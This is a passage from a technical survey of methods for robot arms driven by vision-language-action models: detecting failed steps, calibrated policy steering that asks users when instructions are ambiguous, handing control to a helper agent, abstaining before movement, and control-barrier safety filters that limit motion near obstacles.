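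A detector can run more often than the planner, but it also takes time to produce a result. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* therefore tests success detection both with unlimited time and with the model's delay taken into account. RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second per result on a data-centre chip, which is fast enough to check every second. But Chen tested it on finished attempts and warns that high confidence doesn't make it a safety monitor.

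### What to do with "uncertain"

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a step is finished. One person labelled 200 community recordings for Chen and marked 65 of them as unclear. A detector that can output only "done" or "not done" has to pick one even in such cases. Hu and colleagues used a detector that could also output "uncertain".

How wide the uncertain range should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a false "done" costs 9 minutes of clearing up, a false "not done" costs 1 minute, and a second look takes 0.3 minutes and settles the matter. If $p$ is the probability that the step is finished, the expected costs in minutes are

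$$\text{"done"}: 9(1-p), \qquad \text{"not done"}: p, \qquad \text{look again}: 0.3.$$

Looking again has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between 0.30 and about 0.97. The range is lopsided because the robot needs much stronger evidence to move on than to keep working. These cut-offs work only if $p$ is calibrated, so a team would need labelled attempts from its own kitchen to set them.

When the verdict is "uncertain", the robot should pause if it can do so safely, and the planner should not record the step as done. Repeating the command immediately is risky because a second attempt could knock the bowl out of the microwave if it is already inside. The robot can first move its arm out of the camera's way or use another camera. If the doubt is about contact, a physical test may be better than another image. For example, the robot can lift the bowl a centimetre and check whether the force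 on its wrist changes.

If that doesn't settle it, the robot can ask a person a specific question, such as "Is the door latched?" If nobody is available, the planner should treat the outcome as unknown and choose a command that is safe either way, such as moving the empty gripper clear of the door. Asking about every doubtful result would soon become tiresome, since a ten-step task with one check per step would lead to two or three questions at the rates in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

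## Judging the plan by what the controller can do

KnowNo estimates only whether a step is the right one, while a monitor such as SAFE estimates only whether the arm can carry it out. If a robot has both estimates before it moves, it can prefer steps that are both right and feasible, or get help if it finds none.

### SayCan's product

The simplest way to combine the two estimates is to multiply them. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, did this with SayCan, a kitchen robot with a menu of short skills such as "pick up the sponge". A language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a useful next step. A value function, which is a network that learns from successes and failures, estimates how likely the skill is to succeed given what the camera shows. The robot executes the skill with the highest product:

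$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $\ell_\pi$ is the written description of skill $\pi$, $i$ is the instruction, $s$ is the current state, and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill succeeds. The formula assumes that a successful skill makes progress with a probability equal to its usefulness, and that a failed skill makes no progress.

Checking a plan against what the controller can do often helps. If no sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" has a low chance of success, so "find a sponge" comes first. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time, compared with 67% without the value functions that estimate each skill's chance of success. The gap was widest, at 64% to 18%, for instructions where the right plan depended on the current situation, such as whether the robot was already holding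 a can.

Suppose someone asks for "the bowl". The planner gives the plastic bowl a usefulness of 0.6, but that bowl is wedged behind a kettle, so the chance of grasping it is only 0.3. The metal bowl has a usefulness of 0.3 and a 0.9 chance of a successful grasp. The products are 0.18 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the metal bowl because it is easier to grasp, even though the plastic one was probably the right choice.

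The product also doesn't show why a score is low. A usefulness of 0.9 with a 0.3 chance of success gives 0.27 as well, but in that case the request is clear and the robot needs help with the movement. With the metal bowl, the robot can make the movement but should ask which bowl the user meant.

The robot also cannot decline to act, so it executes the top-scoring skill even if the highest product is 0.02. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, the robot chose the right sequence for all 21 requests but completed only 33% of them. The formula treats every failure as a lack of progress, so a broken glass counts the same as a missed grasp.

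Another mismatch arose because the value functions came from reinforcement learning, while imitation produced the more reliable movements. When the arm used a skill learned by imitation, the value of 0.9 could describe a different controller from the one moving it.

### Ten imagined attempts

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy replace the single product with a set of predicted outcomes. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, first predicts what the controller would do and then assesses whether the user would want it.

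The controller, a diffusion policy, proposes an action chunk. A world model predicts what the cameras would show afterwards, and the controller proposes its next chunk from that predicted image. The two alternate until the sequence covers a whole phase of the task, such as grasping a cup or placing it. The sequence needs to be this long because the result of a single chunk would look much the same whichever bin the robot was heading for. The system produces ten of these sequences from different random starts.

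A vision-language model then describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin". The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds "none of the above" as an option. Another vision-language model, the verifier, gives each option a probability, and the software uses a conformal threshold to choose which options to keep.

If one outcome remains, the robot executes the actions that led to it. If several options remain, it asks the user a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and checks again. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and demonstrate.

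KnowNo also offers a list of options ending in "not listed", but a planner generates that list without reference to the arm. Here, the option "the plastic bowl is in the microwave" can appear only if at least one imagined attempt ended that way.

There is some evidence that predicted outcomes are a better guide for choosing actions than value functions. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) compared several ways of checking the predicted outcomes of candidate actions with a method that ranks actions by a learned value. All the outcome checks did better on average across four simulated tasks.

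### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Unlike KnowNo, policy steering requires the prediction set to contain every acceptable option, which changes the score for a calibration task:

$$\kappa = 1 - \min_{i}\ \min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_i^*} P(y \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the situation at the $i$-th check in the task, $\mathcal{Y}_i^*$ is the set of correct options there, and $P$ is the verifier's probability. Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in a bin", and the verifier gives the left bin 0.55 and the right bin 0.40. The user could want either bin. KnowNo would score this example by the higher probability, giving $1 - 0.55 = 0.45$. Policy steering uses the lower one, giving $1 - 0.40 = 0.60$, so the threshold has to be loose enough to keep both bins, which prompts a question.

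If an example has two correct options, they can't both have a probability above 0.5, so it scores at least 0.5. In the team's calibration data, nearly all the ambiguous tasks scored between 0.5 and 0.7, while most of the others scored below 0.5. With 80 examples and a 15% error rate, the threshold is the 69th smallest score, so the ambiguous half of the data largely determined it.

If $\hat q$ is that threshold and $C(x_i)$ is the set of options with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$, the theorem states that

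$$P\big(\mathcal{Y}_i^* \subseteq C(x_i)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

at any check in a new task from the same distribution. The proof follows KnowNo's argument for whole plans: if the lowest-rated correct option at any check is within the threshold, every other correct option is too.

The theorem guarantees that the set contains the correct options but doesn't rule out extra ones, so it doesn't fully support the team's conclusion that the robot will choose the right response in at least 85% of cases. If the arm can't do the task, the only correct option is "none of the above". A set containing both "none of the above" and "left bin" would satisfy the theorem, but the robot would ask a question when it needed a demonstration. How often this happens depends on the size of the sets, which only testing can show.

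### Weighting by what the user might mean

To keep the sets small, the team changes how the verifier computes its probabilities. If the instruction is "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten imagined attempts end with the block in the right-hand hole, a model given only this list tends to choose that hole with great confidence, although the user may be left-handed.

The system therefore has the model list the user's possible intentions, estimate the probability of each, and then rate the options separately for each intention:

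$$P(y \mid \ell, L) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \ell, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid L)$$

$L$ is the instruction, $\ell$ is the list of described outcomes, and $\theta$ is a possible intention. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user being right-handed and 0.3 to the user being left-handed. For a right-handed user, it assigns 0.95 to "right-hand hole" and 0.05 to "none"; for a left-handed user, these values are swapped. Weighting these values by the probability of each handedness gives 0.68 for "right-hand hole" and 0.32 for "none". If both outcomes pass the threshold, the robot asks the user. If the user then says "left", the next check should leave only "none", and the robot requests a demonstration.

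The model writes these probabilities out as numbers. This worked better than reading the probabilities of its answer tokens, which were often biased towards certain options. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite with LLaVA, so the result may depend on the newer model or on the more structured questions. Because the probabilities are written out, the method can work with models that don't expose token probabilities.

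### How well policy steering worked

The team set an 85% target, calibrated on 80 tasks and tested on 40, with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous instructions. In simulation, the robot had to fit a square nut over a peg. A real arm placed a cup in one of two bins and inserted a block into one of two holes.

Intent weighting let the prediction sets reach the coverage target with fewer questions than the alternatives. When the model reasoned step by step instead, the robot often asked nearly every time. The simulated task used new instructions for testing. The real cup task drew its test instructions from the same list as its calibration instructions, so it tested new predicted outcomes but not new wording.

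The next table shows results from the real cup task, with 20 trials for each kind of instruction. The uncalibrated verifier also chooses among imagined outcomes, but without a conformal threshold.

| Method | Completed, clear instructions | Completed, ambiguous instructions | Wrong action executed, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 35% | 35% | – |
| Uncalibrated verifier | 80% | 50% | 40% |
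| Policy steering | 85% | 65% | 10% |
| Policy steering after learning | 90% | 80% | 20% |

On clear instructions, most of the gain came from imagining several attempts and choosing one. Calibration mattered when the instruction was vague, mainly because it reduced wrong actions. After learning from demonstrations, the robot completed more tasks and no longer asked for any demonstrations, but it executed the wrong action in four trials instead of two. A difference of two trials is too small to tell whether it had become overconfident.

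The team measured human effort as the share of steps in each attempt on which a person intervened. They compared policy steering with two established methods. In the first, a person watches and takes over whenever they see fit. In the second, the robot requests a takeover when several copies of its policy disagree.

| Task | Policy steering | Human-triggered | Ensemble-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
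| Cup placing | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block insertion | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

A question counts as one intervention step. In a 300-step attempt, one question would add about 0.003 to the rate, whereas taking over the arm for 30 steps would add 0.10. Reading and answering a question can take several seconds, so this way of counting favours policy steering, and a more realistic count could erase its small lead on block insertion. But the measure also leaves out the time people spend watching the robot in the human-triggered method, which is probably the larger burden.

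The ensemble triggered more takeovers on every task. Disagreement between copies of a policy doesn't show whether the outcomes differ in ways the user cares about.

The robot learns from each demonstration by training a small extra network on the difference between the person's actions and its own. It then uses this correction in only five of the ten imagined attempts, so it keeps its old abilities if the correction is bad. The team has to recalibrate the verifier afterwards because the controller's behaviour has changed.

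### When the predicted outcome is wrong

The theorem assumes that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions are accurate and complete. If the predicted video shows the block sliding into the hole when it would really jam, the verifier cannot detect the error. The team blames the world model for the weaker results on the nut and block tasks, where success depends on precise contact.

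*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes the same danger in training. A policy trained inside a world model can learn movements that look successful on video but are physically wrong, and a vision-language judge may accept them. The method replays the same actions in the world model with different random noise, and treats the success as unreliable if the judge's verdict changes. A planner could use the same test before acting. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, includes a similar signal, disagreement among several copies of a world model.

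World models can also be too optimistic about risky actions. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, had a robot slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same tilt can deliver the egg or flip it, depending on how slippery the spatula is, which the cameras don't show. Their method searches for the worst plausible outcome, using conformal prediction to decide which outcomes count as plausible. Choosing actions by these pessimistic predictions raised the success rate from 35% to 70%.

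In a related simulated task, where the robot tilted one block to slide another off it, the policy alone succeeded 44% of the time, and intervening based on ordinary predictions raised that only to 45%. The pessimistic version reached 73%. Without the rule against unfamiliar predicted states, success fell to zero, because the search could always find a prediction in which the block fell.

### A success estimate inside the controller

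Imagining and describing ten attempts takes far too long to repeat for every chunk. Judgment-in-the-Loop is a method that needs no imagined attempts. It produces the success estimate $q$ that Li and colleagues use to decide when GPT-6 Astra should take over.

The method adds one token to the last step of forming a world action model's next chunk. The token can read the model's internal video and action features, but those features can't read the token, so adding it doesn't change the robot's movements. A small network converts the token's final state into $q$. The original model is frozen, and the addition has 13 million trainable parameters in a system of about six billion.

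Training requires only attempts labelled as successes or failures. Like Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' predictor, this one learns partly from its own later estimates. The target for chunk $k$ in an attempt with $T$ chunks is

$$G_k = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-k-1}\lambda^{n-1} q_{k+n} + \lambda^{T-k-1}\,Y,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. With two chunks still to come, the next estimate has a weight of 0.2, the one after it 0.16, and the outcome 0.64. If the estimates were 0.7 and 0.4 and the attempt failed, the target would be about 0.20.

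A predictor that had memorised how a scene ended would pass its overconfidence back to earlier chunks of that scene. To prevent this, Li and colleagues divide the training scenes in half and compute each half's targets with a predictor trained on the other half. This reduced the calibration error from 8.7% to 3.1%. Training on outcomes alone gave 6.8%, and their version of SAFE gave 16.4%.

The figures on missed failures need more caution. With a threshold that interrupts 15% of successful attempts, the token missed 13.8% of failures, compared with 33.6% for SAFE. But the world action model in this test, Fast-WAM, had trained only on tidy scenes. It succeeded in 77.76% of attempts in tidy scenes and 1.92% in randomised ones. If the test contained equal numbers of each, as its totals suggest, a rule that flagged every randomised scene would miss about 18% of failures and interrupt only about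 2% of successes.

A second test removes this shortcut. Li and colleagues returned the simulator to exactly the same state 1,000 times and compared two chunks, one that led to success and one that led to failure. The token gave the better chunk a higher score in 86.7% of pairs, and SAFE did so in 74.3%. Recognising the scene can't help here, so the token's score must depend on something about the action itself.

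### Handing over to Astra and taking control back

When $q$ falls below the takeover threshold, the Astra agent locates the objects with a depth camera and runs ready-made actions such as regrasping and placing. After each action, the world action model proposes its own chunk, and it takes back control once $q$ reaches a return threshold, set 0.05 above the takeover threshold. In one attempt at sweeping up paper balls, the robot held a brush by the tip of its handle. $q$ dropped, so Astra put the brush down and picked it up nearer the middle, and the world action model then finished sweeping.

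When Astra controlled 30% of chunks, Fast-WAM's success rate on the simulated benchmark rose from 39.8% to 74.5%, a 57.6% cut in failures. An agent that controlled every chunk reached 88.4%. Each attempt took 16.8 seconds with Fast-WAM alone, 31.4 seconds with Astra controlling 30% of chunks, and 94.6 seconds with the agent controlling all of them.

On a real arm, with 50 attempts at each of three tasks, the combination raised Fast-WAM's average success from 44.0% to 82.0% and a second model's from 50.7% to 86.0%. Astra alone reached 89.3%.

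The calibrated number, $q$, is the chance that the world action model would succeed if it carried on alone. It doesn't estimate whether Astra would do better. If $q$ is 0.4 on a task like inserting tubes into a rack, which Astra never managed in Zhang and colleagues' tests, handing control to Astra makes things worse. Li and colleagues also measured calibration on attempts without takeovers. After Astra has moved things around, the robot may be in a position that Fast-WAM would never have reached by itself, so $q$ may be less reliable just when the system uses it to decide whether to return control to Fast-WAM.

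Other triggers respond more slowly. *PICA* (2026) also reads a VLA's features to decide when to call Astra, but it combines several recent decisions before each call and then waits a set period before calling again. This filters out brief false alarms. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a method of this kind reached 65.1% with the same budget.

*Body and Soul* (2026) waits for physical evidence. A vision-language model first rewords the command, for example by naming "the green-handled peeler", and normally takes over only after two confirmed failures at the same stage. Rewording takes little effort and could fix the phrasing problems that Hu and colleagues found. Two missed grasps are acceptable if the object is a peeler, but perhaps not if it is a wine glass. (A dropped object, an unsafe movement or the wrong object in the gripper can justify an earlier takeover.)

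### Learning from the takeovers

Astra's successful takeovers are also demonstrations of what the controller couldn't do. Li and colleagues combine them with the controller's own successes and its original training data to train a second copy of its action network. They then use $q$ to choose between the old network and the new one. Without any calls to Astra, this raised success from 39.8% to 63.4% in simulation and from 44.0% to 68.7% on the real arm.

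Running the new network all the time raised success by 42.7 points in the conditions where Fast-WAM had been worst, but lowered it by 24.6 points in those Fast-WAM had mastered. When $q$ was used to choose between the networks, success rose by 39.3 points in the first group and fell by 0.4 points in the second.

Li and colleagues describe this trade-off with a formula for the change in success when the new network replaces the old one:

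$$\Delta(p) = (1-\alpha)(c - p)$$

Here $p$ is the old network's chance of success, $c$ is the success rate that training on takeovers alone would produce, and $\alpha$ is how much of the old behaviour survives. Replacement helps where $p$ is below $c$ and does harm where $p$ is above it. They equate $\alpha$ with the share of old behaviour in the training data, which was 75%. That can't be right, because it would limit the gain to 25 points. The straight-line shape still fits their results. With $\alpha$ at about 0.23 and $c$ at about 0.59, the formula matches the changes in the worst conditions, in the mastered conditions and overall to within a point.

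### Refusing before the first movement

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) describes a method that decides once, before the robot moves. It combines a VLA's internal image and instruction features and measures their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of three clusters of familiar examples. A small network uses this distance to choose one of three options.

"Act" runs the VLA as usual, and "abstain" stops the attempt. For "think", the robot uses the VLA's own vision-language model to describe the scene and suggest subgoals, adds this text to the instruction, and measures the distance again. If the result is still not "act", the robot abstains. The researchers had few real examples of "think", so they made artificial ones by blending the features of successful and failed attempts.

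On a low-cost arm, the VLA alone succeeded in 40 of 90 attempts across familiar, partly unfamiliar and very unfamiliar tasks. With the new check, it succeeded in 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The more useful result is that, with the check, the robot moved in only 50 attempts and succeeded in 48 of them. It did not move in the other 40, and by Izzo and colleagues' count, 34 of these would have failed.

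The check delays the first movement by about half a second, or 1.6 seconds if it triggers more reasoning. It runs only once, so it can't respond if someone moves the bowl halfway through the task. It also handles vague instructions badly. Some of the very unfamiliar tasks were worded ambiguously, and the robot could only reason further or refuse, when a short question might have been enough.

### Which errors each design recognises

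| | Policy steering | Judgment-in-the-Loop | Act, Think or Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before each phase, two or three times per task | Every chunk, about every 0.7 seconds | Once, before the first movement |
| Added work | Ten imagined attempts, descriptions and several model queries | 1.6 ms, plus Astra's time after a takeover | 0.5 to 1.6 seconds |
| Data | Attempts to train a world model, plus 80 labelled tasks | Labelled successes and failures | Labelled successes and failures |
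| Vague instruction | Asks | Usually not recognised | Reasons or refuses |
| Task beyond the controller | Requests a demonstration | Calls Astra | Refuses |
| Object slips during a movement | Not before the next phase | Can react at the next chunk | Missed |

If the user said "the bowl", a robot using policy steering can ask which one they meant when some imagined attempts end with the metal bowl in the microwave and others with the plastic one. Judgment-in-the-Loop, by contrast, estimates only the chance that the controller will succeed at the command it is given, so $q$ may still be 0.95 when that command names the metal bowl.

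If the plastic bowl slips in the gripper, Judgment-in-the-Loop can call for help within a second, while policy steering finishes the phase first. Either could miss the mislabelled bowl. The predicted video would show a grey bowl that the vision-language model could describe as plastic, and $q$ measures only whether attempts like this one tend to succeed.

The two methods also need different data. For the real arm, policy steering used 350 recorded attempts to train the world model, and people had to label every correct outcome in the calibration tasks. Judgment-in-the-Loop needs only a success or failure label for each attempt, which a simulator can supply automatically.

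### Act, ask, hand over or learn

Policy steering requests a demonstration whenever the arm can't do a task, even if the task will never come up again. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, a planner that instead chooses responses to minimize total cost over a series of tasks. It can have the robot act, ask for a preference, ask for a lesson in a new skill, or leave the task to a person.

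In their simulations, a robot attempt cost 10 units, a question about preferences 20, a task done by a person 80, and a lesson 50, 100 or 200 depending on how hard the person found teaching. A failed attempt added a penalty of 100. Suppose the robot asks one question about preferences, and a lesson costs 100 and always works. For $n$ similar tasks, learning costs $100 + 20 + 10n$, and leaving them to the person costs $80n$. The person should do a single task, because learning would cost 130 rather than 80, but the lesson is worthwhile for two tasks, when learning costs 140 rather than 160. If a lesson costs 200, it becomes worthwhile at four similar tasks.

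Finding the best combination for a long list of tasks is slow because one lesson can serve many later tasks. Deciding where to build warehouses has the same structure, since each warehouse has a fixed opening cost and then serves nearby customers cheaply. Vats and colleagues could therefore use a fast approximate method from work on warehouse placement.

In a test with a real arm that sorted 20 objects from a conveyor belt, COIL's average cost over four runs was 870, compared with 1,075 for a planner that asked about preferences whenever it was unsure. COIL asked 1.5 preference questions per run, while the other planner asked 14. Most of the other planner's questions were wasted, because it asked how the user wanted an object handled and then left that object to the user anyway.

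In a fifth run, the robot couldn't learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because its shiny surface interfered with the camera. COIL lowered its estimated chance that a lesson would work and left the remaining mugs to the person, while the other planner kept asking for the same lesson. A robot that requests demonstrations needs a limit like this, or it will keep asking for help with things it can't learn.

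COIL needs the list of tasks in advance. A factory may have that list, but a household robot would have to estimate how often someone will want a bowl put in the microwave.

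## Limiting unsafe motion at the last step

All the checks so far rely on a model's estimates, and a model can be confident but wrong. A robot can therefore have a final safety filter between the controller and the motors. The filter only limits how close each movement brings the robot to nearby objects, regardless of how confident the planner or controller is.

A VLA trained to avoid obstacles still needs this layer. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) tested π0.5 on simulated tasks with obstacles. The model collided in 75.7% of attempts without extra training, and in 60.3% after fine-tuning on demonstrations that contained no obstacles. Fine-tuning on 500 collision-free demonstrations per task worked much better, but the model still collided in 10.0% of attempts at the hardest tasks that involved avoiding a human hand.

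### Control barrier functions

Most filters for robot arms use a control barrier function. The designer defines a safety margin $h$, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem for each command:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $u_{\text{VLA}}$ is the movement that the controller proposes, $u^*$ is the movement the robot makes, $\dot h$ is how fast the margin is changing, and $\alpha$ is a rate that the designer chooses. Of the movements that shrink the margin no faster than $\alpha$ times its current size, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed movement.

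Suppose the robot's hand is 0.30 m from an obstacle and must stay at least 0.10 m away. The margin is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 m. With a rate of 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 m/s. If the VLA outputs an approach speed of 0.3 m/s, the filter changes nothing. If it outputs 0.6 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.2 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

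The speed limit falls as the hand gets closer, from 0.2 m/s at a distance of 0.20 m to zero at 0.10 m. A higher rate makes the filter intervene later and brake harder. With a rate of 10, a hand moving at 0.4 m/s would not slow down until it was 4 cm from the 0.10 m minimum distance.

If the obstacle is moving, its speed matters too. If someone's arm approaches the robot's hand at 0.5 m/s and the margin may shrink at no more than 0.4 m/s, the hand has to back away at at least 0.1 m/s.

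If the robot starts in a safe position and every command meets the condition, the margin never becomes negative. This mathematical guarantee requires that the robot has accurate position data for everything, that it moves as commanded, and that at least one available movement always meets the condition.

### Turning perception error into a margin

Suppose the camera's distance estimate could be wrong by 0.05 m. The obstacle that seems to be 0.30 m away might be only 0.25 m away. The margin might then be only 0.15 m, so the speed limit falls from 0.4 to 0.3 m/s.

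Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove a general version of this calculation. Their condition is

$$\dot h(\hat x, u) - \varepsilon\,\big(a + b\,\lVert u \rVert\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(\hat x),$$

where $\hat x$ is the robot's estimate of the situation and $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error in it. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how much an error in the estimate could change the calculation. In the example, $b$ is zero and $a$ is 2 per second, so the correction is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 m/s, which again gives 0.3 m/s. If an error could also change how a movement affects the margin, for instance because the robot is unsure which direction the obstacle is in, $b$ is positive and faster movements need a larger correction.

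Perception uncertainty therefore slows the robot gradually, without a separate threshold for stopping. But a large error bound can make the robot useless. If the distance could be wrong by 0.20 m, a hand 0.30 m away couldn't move any closer. If the bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

Sometimes no movement satisfies the stricter condition. Dean and colleagues note that designers often let the filter break the condition at a heavy penalty, so that it can always return a movement. The condition is then a strong preference rather than a strict limit. Dean and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Segway. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) later applied the approach to a real Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera.

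### Adding a filter to a VLA

A VLA doesn't output a list of obstacles, so a filter needs its own way to find them. The filter also has to exclude the object the robot is supposed to touch from those obstacles, or the robot could never pick anything up.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a filter called AEGIS. At the start of a task, a vision-language model uses the instruction and its view of the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object, and depth cameras measure its shape. AEGIS then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the object, puts another around the robot's hand, and uses the distance between them as the margin. The filter's calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds per command.

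The team built SafeLIBERO to test AEGIS by adding obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target object or in the robot's path. Each task has 50 attempts with each obstacle placement, for 1,600 in all. With π0.5 as the controller, AEGIS raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Without a filter, OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 26.2% of attempts.

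A filter can improve task success because a collision often spoils the task. In some unfiltered attempts, the robot knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. On the long tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with AEGIS.

The AEGIS guarantee holds only if the system has picked the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. Hu, Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, the detector may misplace the obstacle, or the software may discard too many outlying depth points and make the obstacle look smaller than it is. AEGIS also guards only the hand, so the forearm can still hit something.

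### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, so it doesn't respond if someone later moves the obstacle. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, update the scene at every step with a fast object tracker. They identify the object the robot is supposed to touch using one of π0.5's attention heads, which are components that determine which parts of the image influence the model's next output. The head they chose reliably focuses on the object the arm is about to approach. The filter treats all other tracked objects as obstacles, and if the head doesn't clearly focus on one object, it treats them all as obstacles.

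This filter, KNOWS, was compared with a simplified version of AEGIS that gets the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator but never updates it. When the obstacle moved during the attempt, the robot collided in 76% of attempts without a filter, 71% with simplified AEGIS and 27% with KNOWS, averaged over four sets of tasks. When the obstacles stayed still, it collided in 27% of attempts with KNOWS and 21% with simplified AEGIS.

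Reading the target from the VLA takes only 0.8 milliseconds, but it makes the filter depend on the model it is supposed to guard. If π0.5 reaches for the metal bowl instead of the plastic one, the filter will stop treating the metal bowl as an obstacle. The same attention reading, taken early in 80 long attempts, also separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.89.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS with a filter that puts five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, and follows the obstacle by tracking small patches of the camera image. Over six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, collisions fell from 65.6% of attempts to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. A collision was any disturbance that moved the obstacle by more than a millimetre. If only attempts where the robot touched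 the obstacle are counted, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

Better perception would prevent some of the remaining collisions, but most would still occur. In the condition where the obstacle moved furthest, the robot collided in 30.3% of attempts when the filter kept using the obstacle's original position, 22.4% with tracking, and 18.4% when the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact shape and position. The elbow and upper arm had no protection, and the filter only approximated how the forearm would move.

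The filter tolerated small errors in the obstacle's position. When the estimated position of a stationary obstacle was shifted by 25 mm, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions, and at 50 mm it kept 73%. In tests on a real low-cost arm, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, but the filter also reduced the number of completed tasks from 13 to 11.

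### Protecting the whole arm and what it holds

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, avoid naming obstacles at all. Their filter divides the space around the robot into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark which ones are occupied. It then computes a smooth safety margin from this map by solving Poisson's equation,

$$\nabla^2 h = f, \quad f < 0 \ \text{in free space}, \qquad h = 0 \ \text{on every surface}.$$

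In two dimensions, the solution looks like a rubber sheet pinned down at the edges of the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else, and the height of the sheet is the margin. The filter checks this margin at hundreds of points on the arm and on any object in the gripper. The held object needs protection too, because a bowl can hit a bottle even when the gripper is well clear of the bottle.

On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Leaving out the points on the held object reduced the share to 76.7%. AEGIS reached 73.0% in the same tests, even though Wilkinson and colleagues gave it the obstacle's correct name each time.

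VLPSA is clearly better than AEGIS at avoiding collisions, but it finishes fewer tasks. It succeeded in 55.5% of attempts, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS and 49.1% for the unfiltered VLA. The two filters finished the task without a collision about equally often, in 52.1% of attempts for VLPSA and 54.4% for AEGIS. With VLPSA, the robot avoided a collision but left the task unfinished in 39% of attempts, compared with 19% with AEGIS. Avoiding more collisions is worth leaving more tasks unfinished if the obstacle is a person's hand, but probably not if it is a cardboard box.

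On a real arm, the VLA produced 10 action chunks per second, while the filter ran 150 times per second using a map updated 40 times per second. In one trial, the robot twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The setup required two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, far more sensing than most VLAs use.

The table shows results for the four filters, all with π0.5 as the controller. The tests use different obstacles and different definitions of a collision, so results can be compared fairly only within each row.

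| Filter | Obstacles | What it must perceive correctly | Attempts without a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Still | Which object is in the way, and its shape | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| KNOWS | Moving | Every object's position, and the VLA's target | 24% → 73% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter | Mostly moving | Which object is in the way, its shape and its movement | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
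| VLPSA | Still | All occupied space, the target, and the size of the held object | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

### Filtering a whole chunk

Filtering each action separately can make the arm jerk, because each correction is computed without accounting for the next. Cui and colleagues instead adjust a whole action chunk at once. Their filter keeps the new chunk close to the proposed one, penalises sudden changes between consecutive actions, and applies the barrier condition to each predicted position. The filter can violate this condition, but each violation adds a penalty.

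The paper gives one example on a real robot, in which a bottle stood between a bowl and the plate where the bowl had to go. π0 knocked the bottle over without the filter, but the arm went around it when the filter was on. The paper reports no success or collision rates for the filter, so the example shows only that the method can work. The filter also runs only once per chunk, so it can't respond to a hand that enters the robot's path halfway through a chunk.

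VLPSA avoids this trade-off by treating the chunk as a path to follow and filtering the movement along it at a higher rate. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the barrier conditions earlier, while the VLA is still forming the chunk.

### Allowing for errors in movement

A filter also has to predict where the robot will be after a command. A wheeled robot slides further on ice than on concrete, and an arm may overshoot more with a full pan than with an empty gripper. A single error margin for all these cases will be too large for some and too small for others.

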